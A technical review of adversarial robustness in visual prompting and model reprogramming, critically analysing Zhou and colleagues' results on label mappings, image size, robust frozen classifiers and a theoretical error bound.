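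The amount of training data could explain the difference between pets and traffic signs. Zhou and colleagues describe 3,680 training images for OxfordPets and 39,209 for GTSRB. Flowers102, the worst case, has 1,020, or ten per class, while the pattern and the linear layer together have 252,630 learned values. A small dataset also means less training in total, since every run lasts 60 epochs. The prompt would be trained on about 61,000 attacked images on Flowers102 and 3 million on CIFAR-10. Poor results could come from memorising the few training images or from stopping too early. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the training images, which would help tell these apart.

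The Food101 result is hard to explain this way. Food101 has 750 training images per class, compared with 500 for CIFAR-100, and almost the same number of classes, yet its robust accuracy is 5.82%, against 24.55% for CIFAR-100. Dishes may be harder to tell apart than the CIFAR-100 classes, and accuracy after clean training is about 13 points lower on Food101, but that difference seems too small to account for the whole gap.

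The exact splits are somewhat uncertain because Cai and colleagues list different sizes for several of these datasets, including 4,093 training images for Flowers102 and 15,888 for SUN397. The comparison between Food101 and CIFAR-100 holds either way, because Food101 still has 500 training images per class under their split.

The remaining factor is image size, which determines how many values the attacker can change. On a CIFAR image or a traffic sign, the attacker controls only about 2% as many values as the network receives. On a 128-pixel image, that rises to about 33%, or 49,152 values.

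Enlarging an image also smooths the attack. Suppose the defender enlarges a 32-pixel image by copying each value into a block of 7 by 7 pixels. The attacker can then raise or lower the whole block but can't push neighbouring pixels in opposite directions. For a linear classifier with weights w₁ to w₄₉ on that block, the attack can change the score by

ε · |w₁ + w₂ + … + w₄₉|, instead of ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₉|).

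If the weights all have the same absolute value but random signs, they mostly cancel, and the attack has about a ninth of its full effect on average. A 128-pixel image is enlarged by a factor of only 1.75, so each value covers about three pixels. With three random signs, the attack has half of its full effect on average, more than four times as much as on the small image.

Real enlargement blends neighbouring values and real networks aren't linear, so these numbers only show the direction of the effect. With bilinear interpolation, every enlarged value is a weighted average of original ones, so the enlarged perturbation stays within the budget. An attacker who works on the enlarged image could therefore copy anything the small-image attacker does, and do much more. The small-image results are a fair test for a system that really receives 32-pixel pictures, but weak evidence about one with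 a higher-resolution camera.

Smoothing can't be the whole explanation. A learned frame surrounds the image without enlarging it, so the attack isn't smoothed. With the frame and a learned linear layer, XCiT-S12 still reached 25.37% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 17.71% on GTSRB after adversarial training. On the four datasets with larger images, it reached between 0.00% and 2.38%. But the attacker still controls far more of the input when the image is larger, since a 32-pixel image fills only 2% of the framed input and a 128-pixel image fills a third.

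Image size is probably an important cause, since it differs in both of the closest comparisons, OxfordPets with GTSRB and Food101 with CIFAR-100. But Zhou and colleagues didn't vary image size, data and classes separately, so their study can't confirm this. Shrinking the Food101 images to 32 pixels and retraining would be a fairly easy test, as would training on a few thousand CIFAR-10 images. The larger tasks aren't inherently impossible, because the same kind of prompt scored between 23% and 47% on them when used with a robust XCiT-S12.

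### Runs that gave up

Some of the increases in robust accuracy in the appendix are not real improvements. One example is XCiT-S12 on SUN397 with a frame and an iterative mapping, which picks one old class for each new one and revises the choice during training. After clean training, it had 30.49% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. After adversarial training, both figures were 2.19%. Equal accuracies this low suggest that the classifier gives every image the same label.

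The class sizes fit this reading. *SUN Database* (Xiao, Ehinger and colleagues, 2014) explains that the pictures were collected through search engines, which returned many more living rooms and bedrooms than airlocks or salt plains. The largest class seems to have about 2,360 images. Princeton University's *SUN Database* page lists 108,754 images in the 397 classes, so always naming the largest class would score about 2.17%. Both accuracies are also 2.19% when the pattern covers the whole image with this mapping, and again with ViT-S+ConvStem.

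The collapsed runs' 2.19% accuracy also suggests that Zhou and colleagues used the uneven SUN397 split they describe, with 75% of the images for training. Cai and colleagues list 19,850 test images, which is exactly 50 for each class. If that test set is balanced, a constant answer would score only 0.25% on it. If Zhou and colleagues did use the uneven split, they had more than 80,000 training images for SUN397, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain its low robust accuracy.

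The same failure occurred on Food101 with a learned linear layer. With a frame around the image, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 67.00% to 1.00%, about what a classifier would score by giving the same answer for every image, since the dataset has 101 classes of equal size. Robust accuracy rose from 0.03% to 0.83%. That is slightly below clean accuracy, so an attacker could still change a few answers, but the classifier was no longer useful.

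Such collapses are more likely under the main objective than under U-AVP's. A classifier that is undecided about every image can still have a lower loss than one that is confidently wrong under attack, and the main objective has no separate term that rewards correct predictions on unattacked images.

### Chest X-rays and an uncertain floor

The highest robust accuracy for an ordinary classifier is on a medical task. Zhou and colleagues reprogrammed a ResNet-18 to classify chest X-rays, using 5,309 images for training and 624 for testing. With a pattern over the whole image and a learned linear layer, clean training gave 74.61% clean accuracy and 40.23% robust accuracy. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 66.79% and raised robust accuracy to 54.30%.

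Whether 54.30% is good depends on how common the largest class is. Zhou and colleagues describe healthy patients and six kinds of infection but don't give the number of test images in each class. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for Covid-19 Detection With Chest X-Ray Images* uses a public X-ray collection with a test set of the same size, with 390 pneumonia patients and 234 healthy people. If the task were only to separate those two groups, answering "pneumonia" every time would score 62.5%, more than the adversarially trained classifier scores under attack. *Dataset Description*, which documents a cleaned version of the collection that Zhou and colleagues used, also has 624 test images but splits pneumonia into bacterial and viral. If the healthy group is the same size there, always choosing the largest class would score at least 37.5%, and the classifier's gain over that could be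 as large as 17 points.

All four clean accuracies after clean training (70.31%, 72.07%, 74.80% and 74.61%) correspond to whole numbers of images out of 512, and none of them does out of 624. The test may have used two full batches of 256 and skipped the remaining 112 images. If those were all pneumonia cases and the task had two classes, always answering "pneumonia" would score 278 out of 512, or 54.30%. That is exactly the robust accuracy above. It is also the clean accuracy of the whole-image pattern with an iterative mapping after adversarial training; after clean training it was 74.80%. The match could be a coincidence, and the paper describes seven classes, not two. But without published class counts and a breakdown of the answers, the X-ray result is weak evidence that an ordinary classifier became robust.

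## How does the label mapping change robustness?

Zhou and colleagues changed only the label mapping and kept the network, form of prompt and attack the same. After adversarial training with a learned frame, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 17.59% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly when a learned linear layer mapped its outputs to the new classes. It classified between 4.70% and 8.24% correctly when each new class was matched to one old class.

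### Four ways to read the old outputs

Suppose a frozen classifier has four old classes (tabby, fox, wolf and sofa) and the new task is to tell cats from dogs, with 100 training images of each. The table gives invented counts of the classifier's top predictions.

| Images | Tabby | Fox | Wolf | Sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, before prompt training | 55 | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| Dogs, before prompt training | 5 | 50 | 40 | 5 |
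| Cats, after one epoch | 60 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Dogs, after one epoch | 5 | 35 | 55 | 5 |

A random mapping doesn't use these counts. It might pair cat with sofa and dog with tabby, and the prompt would then have to make the network classify cats as "sofa".

A frequency mapping uses the first two rows:

1. Run the network on the training images before training the prompt.
2. For each new class, count how often the network gives each old class as its top answer.
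3. Pair the new class with the most frequent old class that isn't already taken.

This pairs cat with tabby and dog with fox, and the pairs stay fixed while the prompt trains.

An iterative mapping repeats the count at the start of every epoch with the current prompt in place, as *AutoVP* (2023) also describes. In the example, the match for dog changes from fox to wolf after the first epoch. Chen, Yao and colleagues introduced this method in *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting* (2022) after noticing that training the prompt changes which old classes match best. When they reprogrammed a ResNet-18 to recognise flowers, the best matches after training included some that the first count had missed, such as "cardoon", "egret" and "paper towel".

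These three mappings compare only the scores of the chosen old classes. If cat is paired with tabby and dog with fox, the classifier outputs "cat" whenever tabby scores higher than fox, however high the wolf score is.

A learned linear layer computes each new class's score from all the old scores. The dog score, for example, might be 0.6 × fox + 0.7 × wolf − 0.2 × tabby, plus terms for the other old classes and a constant. Gradient descent adjusts these weights and constants together with the prompt. With 1,000 old classes and ten new ones, the layer has 10,010 of them.

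A middle option, described in Pin-Yu Chen's overview of reprogramming, is to assign several old classes to each new one and average their probabilities. For example, the probability of "dog" could be the average of those for fox and wolf. This uses more of the output, but with fixed, equal weights. Zhou and colleagues didn't test it.

More elaborate mappings tend to be more accurate on clean images. Li and colleagues list earlier results for an ordinary ResNet-18 with a frame, giving average accuracy over 12 datasets for each mapping: 27.2% for random, 37.2% for frequency, 40.6% for iterative and 56.3% for linear.

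### The order under attack

The next table shows results from Zhou and colleagues for ordinary classifiers after adversarial training at ε = 4/255. Each cell gives robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets, both in per cent.

| Task, network and prompt | Random | Frequency | Iterative | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, frame | 8.24 (25.86) | 6.62 (26.22) | 4.70 (26.62) | 17.59 (40.16) |
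| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, whole image | 3.04 (29.68) | 3.58 (32.25) | 4.45 (30.25) | 24.17 (44.10) |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-S12, frame | 20.97 (48.84) | 20.98 (50.65) | 19.65 (45.76) | 25.37 (53.71) |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-S12, whole image | 19.58 (40.82) | 24.36 (49.82) | 19.93 (39.66) | 44.39 (74.48) |
| GTSRB, XCiT-S12, frame | 12.07 (31.88) | 14.22 (31.26) | 4.72 (9.15) | 17.71 (44.09) |
| GTSRB, XCiT-S12, whole image | 23.21 (44.66) | 11.60 (51.63) | 13.13 (57.33) | 42.66 (87.89) |

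The linear layer has the highest robust and clean accuracy in every row, and also in the other six combinations of these two networks, the two prompts, and the three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB).

The order of the other three is much less clear. On CIFAR-10, all six one-to-one results for ResNet-18 are below the 10% accuracy of always predicting the same class, so none of these mappings produced a useful defence. With the frame, the standard deviation over three runs was 2.43 points for the iterative mapping and 1.66 for the frequency mapping, so the 1.92-point gap between their averages is weak evidence that either is better.

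The gap on GTSRB with XCiT-S12 and a frame is too large to dismiss this way. Robust accuracy is 4.72% with the iterative mapping and 14.22% with the frequency mapping, with standard deviations of 1.20 and 0.56. But clean accuracy with the iterative mapping is only 9.15%. About 52% of its correct predictions survive the attack, compared with 45% for the frequency mapping. Its robust accuracy is lower because the model learned much less of the task, not because its correct predictions are easier to overturn.

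The iterative mapping beats the frequency mapping on clean accuracy in nine of the 12 combinations after clean training, but on robust accuracy in only five after adversarial training. Most of the reversal comes from XCiT-S12, where the iterative mapping is behind in five of six cases. On ResNet-18, the iterative mapping is ahead in four of six cases, but its robust accuracy never reaches 5%.

### Why might matching again every epoch hurt?

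Zhou and colleagues don't explain this, so the following reasons are conjecture.

One possible problem is that the prompt's target changes whenever the label mapping is updated during training. If dog is remapped from fox to wolf, some of what the prompt learned about making dogs look like foxes becomes useless or harmful. With clean images, the prompt may recover quickly, but adversarial training gives a weaker and noisier signal because the attacker changes every image at every step, so the prompt may not recover before the next remapping.

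The counts could also become uninformative. An adversarially trained prompt can lower its loss by making the network respond less to the image, and the network might then predict "fox" for nearly every cat and dog. Only one new class can be mapped to fox, so the other is mapped to an old class that the network predicted for only a handful of images. A few different predictions in the next epoch could change that choice again. A frequency mapping avoids this because it counts predictions before the prompt can distort them.

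Results with the TRADES objective fit both ideas. TRADES keeps a separate loss on clean images, which should help a run keep learning the task. On GTSRB with XCiT-S12 and a frame prompt, it raised the iterative mapping's clean accuracy from 9.15% to 36.75% and its robust accuracy from 4.72% to 11.36%. With a whole-image prompt, robust accuracy rose from 13.13% to 41.14%, fairly close to the linear layer's 53.66% under the same objective. TRADES raised the iterative mapping's robust accuracy in five of the six XCiT-S12 cases but lowered it in all six ResNet-18 cases.

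To test directly whether repeated changes to the label mapping reduce robustness, one could fix the mapping after a few epochs and continue training the prompt. If robust accuracy recovered, the repeated changes would be the cause.

Another weakness of the counts, which the frequency mapping shares, is that they record which old class comes top but not how easily an attacker could change that. An old class that matches a traffic sign very often might still be a fragile choice. This could help explain why the random mapping has the best one-to-one result on GTSRB with a whole-image prompt, though the random pairs might just have been lucky.

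### What can a linear layer do that a prompt can't?

Write the new scores as

s(x) = A f(x + δ) + c,

where f gives the old scores, A is the matrix of learned weights and c holds the constants. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the old scores with respect to the pixels, calculated at x + δ. By the chain rule, the gradients of the new scores are the rows of

A J.

The attacker wants to reduce the lead of the correct class i over some other class j. If a_i and a_j are the corresponding rows of A, a small perturbation can reduce that lead by about

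ε · ‖(a_i − a_j) J‖₁.

In a one-to-one mapping, a_i and a_j each have a single 1, in different positions, so the expression becomes ε times the size of the difference between two rows of J. The mapping determines which two rows are compared, but it can't reweight them or include others. A prompt can change J only by changing the input at which J is evaluated. A linear layer can combine all the rows, so training can search for combinations whose gradients largely cancel while the difference between the classes remains.

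An invented network with two inputs shows the effect. The input r is 0.5 for a typical cat and −0.5 for a typical dog. The input u is 0 for both, and the attacker can change each input by 0.1. There are three old scores:

- tabby = r + 10u
- wolf = −r − 2u
- sofa = 4u

| Scores for cat and dog | Cat's lead, written out | Clean lead | Largest reduction | Lead under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tabby and wolf | 2r + 12u | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
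| tabby and sofa | r + 6u | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| sofa and wolf | r + 6u | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| tabby − 3 × sofa, and wolf | 2r | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Every pair of the original classes separates cats from dogs on clean images but fails under attack. The linear layer removes the attacker's influence through u by subtracting three times the sofa score, even though sofas have nothing to do with the task. It protects dogs equally well, with the signs reversed. No prompt could remove that influence here, because all three scores are linear and a prompt would only add a constant to each.

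Cancellation is much harder in a real network. J changes from image to image, so one fixed A has to work for most of them. The combination that cancels the attack may also cancel the information that separates the classes. Making A smaller doesn't help, because that shrinks the clean lead and the attacker's effect by the same factor.

The argument suggests that where extra learned values act probably matters more than how many there are. Zhou and colleagues emphasise the number instead, observing that adversarial training helps more when a method has more learned values and counting the linear layer as an example. But the linear layer adds less than 7% to the 150,528 values in a whole-image prompt, yet it raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 from at most 4.45% to 24.17%.

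### How much of the gain belongs to the prompt?

Zhou and colleagues' experiments can't answer this, because they never trained the linear layer against attacks without a prompt.

The closest substitute is *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023), which adversarially trained different parts of two ordinary ImageNet transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, on CIFAR-10. As in the reprogramming experiments, the attacker changed the small image before it was enlarged. Training used seven PGD steps and testing used ten, both at ε = 8/255. Each cell gives robust accuracy in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

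| Parts that adversarial training could change | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
| New linear layer only | 0.21 (52.99) | 1.62 (42.13) |
| Linear layer and all biases in the network | 31.19 (56.30) | 35.02 (62.25) |
| Linear layer and ten added tokens in each layer | 31.40 (68.61) | 35.12 (66.90) |
| All weights | 50.45 (87.91) | 51.79 (87.54) |

The linear layer alone gave almost no protection. It did no better with CLIP's image encoder, where robust accuracy was 0.00% and clean accuracy was 74.88%. On Caltech256, a dataset of images of everyday objects, robust accuracy was at most 0.60% for all three networks.

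Their linear layer reads the network's internal features instead of its 1,000 old scores, but this matters less than it might seem. An ImageNet classifier usually computes its old scores from those features with a final linear layer, f = V h + d, where h is the list of features. A new layer on the old scores therefore gives

A f + c = (A V) h + (A d + c),

which is just a linear layer on the features. ResNet-18 has 512 features and ViT-B/16 has 768, both fewer than 1,000. As long as the columns of V are linearly independent, a layer on the old scores can produce exactly the same classifiers as a layer on the features. Training might still find different ones.

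At the same budget of 8/255, Zhou and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 18.35% robust accuracy with a whole-image prompt and a linear layer. Compared with 0.21% and 1.62%, this suggests that the prompt helps. However, the networks differ, and a linear layer could always score 10% by giving the same answer for every image, so the prompt's contribution here may be closer to 8 points than to 17. There is no comparable figure for XCiT-S12's much better 44.39% at ε = 4/255, and a linear layer alone might do considerably better against the smaller attack.

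The bias results are somewhat encouraging for prompts, because a pixel prompt acts as a restricted change to the biases of the first layer. Hua and colleagues found that freely changing the biases in every layer of an ordinary network, together with the linear layer, raised robust accuracy to more than 30%. But this method changes far more biases than a prompt can, and it isn't reliable. On Caltech256, it left Swin-B with 1.44% accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

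On ResNet-18, neither the prompt nor the linear layer seems sufficient alone. With one-to-one mappings, the prompt scores below a classifier that always gives the same answer on CIFAR-10, and evidence from other networks suggests that a linear layer without a prompt would too. My best guess is that the prompt moves images to where some of the network's outputs are less fragile, and the linear layer selects those outputs.

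### You Only Reprogram Once

On clean images, the linear layer can often do most of the work. The one-pass method from Li and colleagues calculates that layer without training the prompt. For each new class k, it averages the old scores of the training images to get a list, μ_k. It also finds one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how scores vary among images of the same class. If π_k is the share of training images in class k, the new score for an image with old scores z is

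z · Σ⁻¹μ_k − ½ μ_k · Σ⁻¹μ_k + log π_k.

This has the same form as a learned linear layer, with Σ⁻¹μ_k as the weights for class k. Old scores that differ between the new classes get large weights, especially if they vary little within each class.

The headline comparison with a frame, 68.6% against 56.3% for a jointly trained prompt and layer, somewhat overstates the method's advantage. Li and colleagues enlarged every image to 192 pixels, while in the older experiments small images stayed at their original size. With the older frame, their method averaged 54.7%, slightly below joint training. With whole-image prompts, where both methods enlarge the image fully, it averaged 69.1%, against 60.8% for joint training.

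Comparing their results with those of Zhou and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much prompt training adds to an ordinary ResNet-18's clean accuracy, though the training details differ between the two papers. All figures are in per cent.

| Task | Enlarged image, layer only | Enlarged image, prompt and layer | Small image in frame, layer only | Small image in frame, prompt and layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
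| CIFAR-10 | 86.9 | 86.18 | 60.7 | 71.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.8 | 68.33 | 36.2 | 46.81 |
| GTSRB | 75.9 | 89.31 | 47.2 | 58.84 |

Training the prompt seems to add nothing for enlarged CIFAR-10 images, but it helps with traffic signs and with small images in a frame. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Li and colleagues kept the calculated layer fixed and trained only a whole-image prompt, which raised accuracy from 60.6% to 83.4%.

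They ran no attacks, so the robustness of the calculated layer is unknown. There is some reason to expect it to be poor, because Σ measures only how clean images vary, not how far an attacker can shift the scores. For example, the averages of two old scores might differ by 1 and 0.1 between two equally common classes, with variances of 1 and 0.01 within each class. The formula gives these scores weights of 1 and 10, so a typical image has a lead of 1 for its correct class. An attacker who can shift each old score by 0.3 can reduce that lead by 3.3, to −2.3, and the image is misclassified. If the layer used only the first score, the same attack would leave a lead of 0.2.

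One setting in the method could reduce this problem. To stabilise the calculation, Li and colleagues blend Σ with a matrix that treats all old scores alike. In this example, an equal blend changes the weights to about 1.33 and 0.39, and the typical image keeps a lead of about 0.17 under attack. They choose the amount of blending from six candidates by clean accuracy on held-out images. Choosing it by accuracy on attacked images would show, with little computation, how robust a linear layer can be without a prompt. Adversarially training only the prompt while keeping that layer fixed would then show what the prompt adds. Li and colleagues trained a prompt this way on SVHN, but with clean images.

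## How much does it help to start from a robust classifier?

A defender who can choose which classifier to freeze can pick one that somebody else has already trained on attacked images. Zhou and colleagues took several of these from RobustBench, a public collection of robust image classifiers, and reprogrammed them as they did the ordinary ones. The prompt still leaves the weights unchanged, but this doesn't protect an ordinary classifier, because somebody must first have run adversarial training on ImageNet.

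These results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a pattern over the whole enlarged image and a learned linear layer. The budget ε applies to both training and testing.

| Frozen classifier | Images used to train the prompt and layer | Clean, ε = 4/255 (%) | Robust, ε = 4/255 (%) | Clean, ε = 8/255 (%) | Robust, ε = 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | clean | 86.18 | 0.40 | 86.18 | 0.25 |
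| Ordinary | attacked | 44.10 | 24.17 | 32.54 | 18.35 |
| Robust | clean | 87.15 | 35.20 | 87.15 | 5.37 |
| Robust | attacked | 82.92 | 54.15 | 73.43 | 31.34 |

At the smaller budget, switching to a robust classifier helps more than adversarially training the prompt, and it doesn't reduce clean accuracy. Doing both helps even more. The combination gives more correct answers overall than the undefended version in the top row once about 6% of images are attacks. An ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained prompt doesn't reach that point until 64% of images are attacks.

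The robust ResNet-18 labels only 48.42% of clean ImageNet images correctly, against 69.75% for the ordinary one. It's a little surprising that this loss doesn't carry over to CIFAR-10 when the image is enlarged and a linear layer is applied to the outputs. With a learned frame, however, switching to the robust model lowers clean accuracy after clean training from 71.62% to 56.70%.

The order changes at 8/255, where the robust classifier with a clean-trained prompt gets only 5.37%, well below the ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained prompt. The robust classifier was trained for a budget of 4/255, and even on ImageNet its accuracy at 8/255 is only 9.88%. Yet combining the robust classifier with an adversarially trained prompt adds 31 points, more than the 23-point sum of their separate gains. Adversarial training of the prompt seems to matter most when the attack is stronger than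 the classifier's weights can handle.

### Which measure matters more depends on the task

The comparison on XCiT-S12, the small vision transformer, is wider. It uses the same kind of prompt and output layer as before, with ε = 4/255. Each cell shows the percentage robust accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| New task | Ordinary classifier, attacked images | Robust classifier, clean images | Robust classifier, attacked images |
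|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.39 (74.48) | 38.52 (91.96) | 57.09 (89.62) |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.55 (52.91) | 22.02 (74.06) | 37.99 (72.88) |
| GTSRB | 42.66 (87.89) | 20.85 (80.62) | 50.37 (79.88) |
| Flowers102 | 0.04 (26.85) | 26.46 (70.17) | 39.93 (72.35) |
| OxfordPets | 4.00 (35.97) | 38.07 (85.90) | 47.14 (86.55) |
| SUN397 | 6.71 (20.02) | 7.97 (56.30) | 24.31 (58.49) |
| Food101 | 5.82 (12.30) | 9.27 (57.77) | 23.26 (52.80) |

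On the three tasks with small images, adversarially training the prompt raises robust accuracy more than switching to a robust classifier does, though on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it also lowers clean accuracy much more. On the four tasks with larger images, the prompt achieves little without robust weights. When the classifier has robust weights, training the prompt on attacked images even raises clean accuracy slightly on flowers, pets and scenes.

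Traffic sign recognition is the only task here where the robust classifier isn't clearly better. It adds 7.7 points of robust accuracy but loses 8 points of clean accuracy, so the ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained prompt gets more answers right if fewer than about half of all images are attacks. The pattern is much the same for ResNet-18 on GTSRB, where robust weights raise robust accuracy only from 37.16% to 39.49% and lower clean accuracy from 76.92% to 69.00%.

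### When the ordinary classifier wins

The clearest exception is also on GTSRB. With XCiT-S12, a whole-image pattern, the TRADES objective and an iterative label mapping, the ordinary classifier reached 68.44% clean accuracy and 41.14% robust accuracy, while the robust classifier reached only 49.65% and 28.70%. Under attack, the ordinary classifier kept about 60% of its correct answers and the robust one about 58%, so the robust classifier did worse mainly because it learned less of the new task.

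Zhou and colleagues report a few smaller exceptions, all with mappings that pair each new class with one old class. For example, on CIFAR-100 with a frame and a frequency mapping, the ordinary XCiT-S12 scored 4.54% and the robust one 2.52%. With a linear layer and a prompt trained on attacked images, the robust classifier scored higher in every comparison they report.

A likely reason is that reprogramming depends on the network's sensitivity to its input, and adversarial training reduces sensitivity to the defender's pattern as well as to the attacker's. With an iterative mapping and clean training on GTSRB, the whole-image pattern brought the ordinary XCiT-S12 to 76.03% clean accuracy but the robust one to only 41.80%. With a one-to-one mapping, the prompt has to make one particular old class score highest for each new class, whereas a linear layer can use smaller differences spread over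 all 1,000 outputs.

Robust weights don't guarantee robustness on a new task, either. On the chest X-rays, a ResNet-18 with a whole-image pattern and linear layer trained on clean images had 40.23% robust accuracy with ordinary weights and 9.57% with robust ones. Training on attacked images instead raised these figures to 54.30% and 55.86%. The floor for this dataset is uncertain, so the ordinary classifier's lead after clean training may come mostly from favouring a common class, but the robust classifier's 9.57% is poor wherever the floor lies.

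### A bound on the error rate under attack

Zhou and colleagues use their theorem, the upper limit on the error rate after reprogramming, to explain why robust classifiers help. It relies on a stricter measure than the error rate, based on the margin, which is half the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class. For a chosen threshold ρ, the loss on an image is

- 1 if the margin is zero or negative,
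- 1 − margin/ρ if the margin is between 0 and ρ,
- 0 if the margin is at least ρ.

The margin risk R is the average of this loss when an attacker makes it as large as possible for each image. If the attacker can make the classifier mislabel an image, the loss for that image is 1, so the margin risk is at least as high as the error rate under attack.

Let f be the frozen classifier, S its original task and T the new one. Let f* be the classifier with the lowest margin risk on S among all those in the same family as f. The theorem is

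error rate under attack on T ≤ R_S(f) + d + R_T(f*) + λ.

The four terms on the right are:

- **R_S(f)**, the margin risk of the frozen classifier on its original task.
- **d**, a measure of how differently classifiers disagree on the two tasks. Take any classifier in the family and measure its disagreement with f under attack, once on the original task and once on the new task with the same prompt and label mapping around both. The largest possible gap between the two measurements is d.
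- **R_T(f*)**, the margin risk on the new task if f* replaced f behind the same prompt and mapping.
- **λ**, the margin risk of f* on the original task, which is a constant.

The proof compares f with f*. On the new task, an attack can fool the reprogrammed f only if f disagrees with f* on the attacked image or f* is wrong too. Their disagreement on the new task exceeds that on the original task by at most d. On the original task, f and f* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most R_S(f) + λ. Adding these bounds gives the theorem.

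For an ordinary classifier, R_S(f) is already 1, so the bound rules nothing out and can't explain the gains from training the prompt on attacked images. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this training may reduce d, but they don't measure d, and a smaller d couldn't bring the bound below 1.

The bound is more likely to fall below 1 for the robust classifiers, since their robust accuracy on ImageNet is between 26.07% and 39.86%. The result depends largely on λ. Nobody knows λ exactly, because it belongs to the best possible classifier in the family, but the most robust classifiers trained so far give a rough idea. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracies of 26% to 64% for the ImageNet classifiers on RobustBench at ε = 4/255. A classifier at the top of that range would have a λ of at least 0.36. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), a very large vision transformer beat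 the earlier record of just under 60% by 11.4 points, reaching about 71%, which gives a λ of at least 0.29.

| Frozen classifier | Robust accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Lowest possible R_S(f) | With λ = 0.36 | With λ = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three ordinary ones | 0 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.29 |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 26.07 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 35.45 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
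| Robust XCiT-S12 | 39.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Even in the best case, this leaves 0.11 for d and R_T(f*) together, so the best classifier f* would need at least 89% robust accuracy on the new task, using a prompt and mapping trained for a different network. No reprogrammed classifier in the paper reaches 60% at this budget. The favourable value of λ also comes from a far larger network than XCiT-S12, which has 26 million weights, so it probably can't be obtained within the same family.

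*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports a different figure for XCiT-S12, 43.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, but this would lower the minimum R_S(f) only from 0.60 to 0.57. The bound is therefore almost certainly above 1 for every robust classifier in the table. Even if the other three terms were zero, it would guarantee XCiT-S12 only 39.86% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the measured 57.09%.

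Zhou and colleagues say that the theorem validates their findings, but it would be just as compatible with the opposite results, because lowering an upper limit on the error rate doesn't have to lower the error rate itself. On GTSRB with TRADES and an iterative mapping, the classifier with the lower R_S(f) made more errors under attack. The experiments are much better evidence than the theorem that starting from a robust classifier helps.

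### What a clean-trained prompt keeps

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Visual Prompting*, looked more closely at prompts trained without attacks. They used four robust ImageNet classifiers and eight new tasks, with either a random or an iterative one-to-one label mapping. They tested the prompts with a single-step gradient attack. Prompts for an ordinary classifier had no robustness, while those for robust classifiers kept some but had lower clean accuracy. The amount of robustness kept varied a lot with the task and the classifier.

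A classifier's robustness on ImageNet was not clearly linked to its robustness after reprogramming. The top entry on a robustness leaderboard may therefore not give the best defence for a new task.

Prompts trained for an ordinary classifier resembled random noise, while those trained for robust classifiers contained textures and recognisable shapes, including what looked like a bird and the letter Z. Li and colleagues attribute this to the gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels, which add up in the prompt during training. These gradients tend to follow visible features of an image in robust classifiers but look like noise in ordinary ones.

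This explanation of the shapes is reasonable, but it doesn't show that they make the classifier robust. The weights could produce both the shapes and the robustness. Li and colleagues describe the prompts as aligned with human perception, but a bird-like pattern in a prompt for flowers doesn't mean that the classifier groups images as people do. Robustness doesn't imply this either, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* states.

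One set of results is, so far, only weak evidence that robust weights aren't needed. In *TARP-VP*, Chen and colleagues trained the frame and linear layer on clean images for six ordinary classifiers. Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 ranged from 0% for one transformer to 57.09% for a ResNet-152. These are the highest values from any point in training. They occurred early, and robust accuracy then declined. With the same kind of prompt and layer at the same ε, Zhou and colleagues measured 0.00% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

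### Converting "adversarial accuracy"

The percentages from Li and colleagues look high beside those from Zhou and colleagues, partly because they measure something else. Their adversarial accuracy counts only the images that the classifier gets right before the attack, and gives the share of those that it still gets right afterwards. To get robust accuracy over all images, one multiplies by clean accuracy:

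robust accuracy = clean accuracy × adversarial accuracy.

A robust ResNet-50 with an iterative mapping had 18.38% clean accuracy on DTD, a dataset of 47 kinds of texture. Its adversarial accuracy was 43.09%, measured only on the images it classified correctly before the attack. It therefore correctly classified 0.4309 × 18.38%, or 7.9%, of all images under attack, compared with about 2% for guessing.

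The conversion changes the comparison between label mappings. Li and colleagues conclude that a better mapping improves clean accuracy but doesn't guarantee that the prompt inherits more robustness. They cite EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, and CIFAR-100. On both, a ResNet-18 has lower adversarial accuracy with the iterative mapping than with the random one. The table adds two other datasets and the converted figures, all in per cent.

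| Dataset | Random: clean | Random: adversarial | Random: robust | Iterative: clean | Iterative: adversarial | Iterative: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 50.72 | 46.45 | 23.6 | 59.20 | 41.21 | 24.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.53 | 75.07 | 2.6 | 11.60 | 65.34 | 7.6 |
| SVHN | 32.23 | 71.67 | 23.1 | 34.47 | 61.67 | 21.3 |
| OxfordPets | 3.27 | 5.83 | 0.2 | 16.60 | 32.84 | 5.5 |

In both examples, the iterative mapping gives more correct answers under attack. The 75.07% for CIFAR-100 is particularly misleading because it is a percentage of only the very few images that the classifier got right before the attack.

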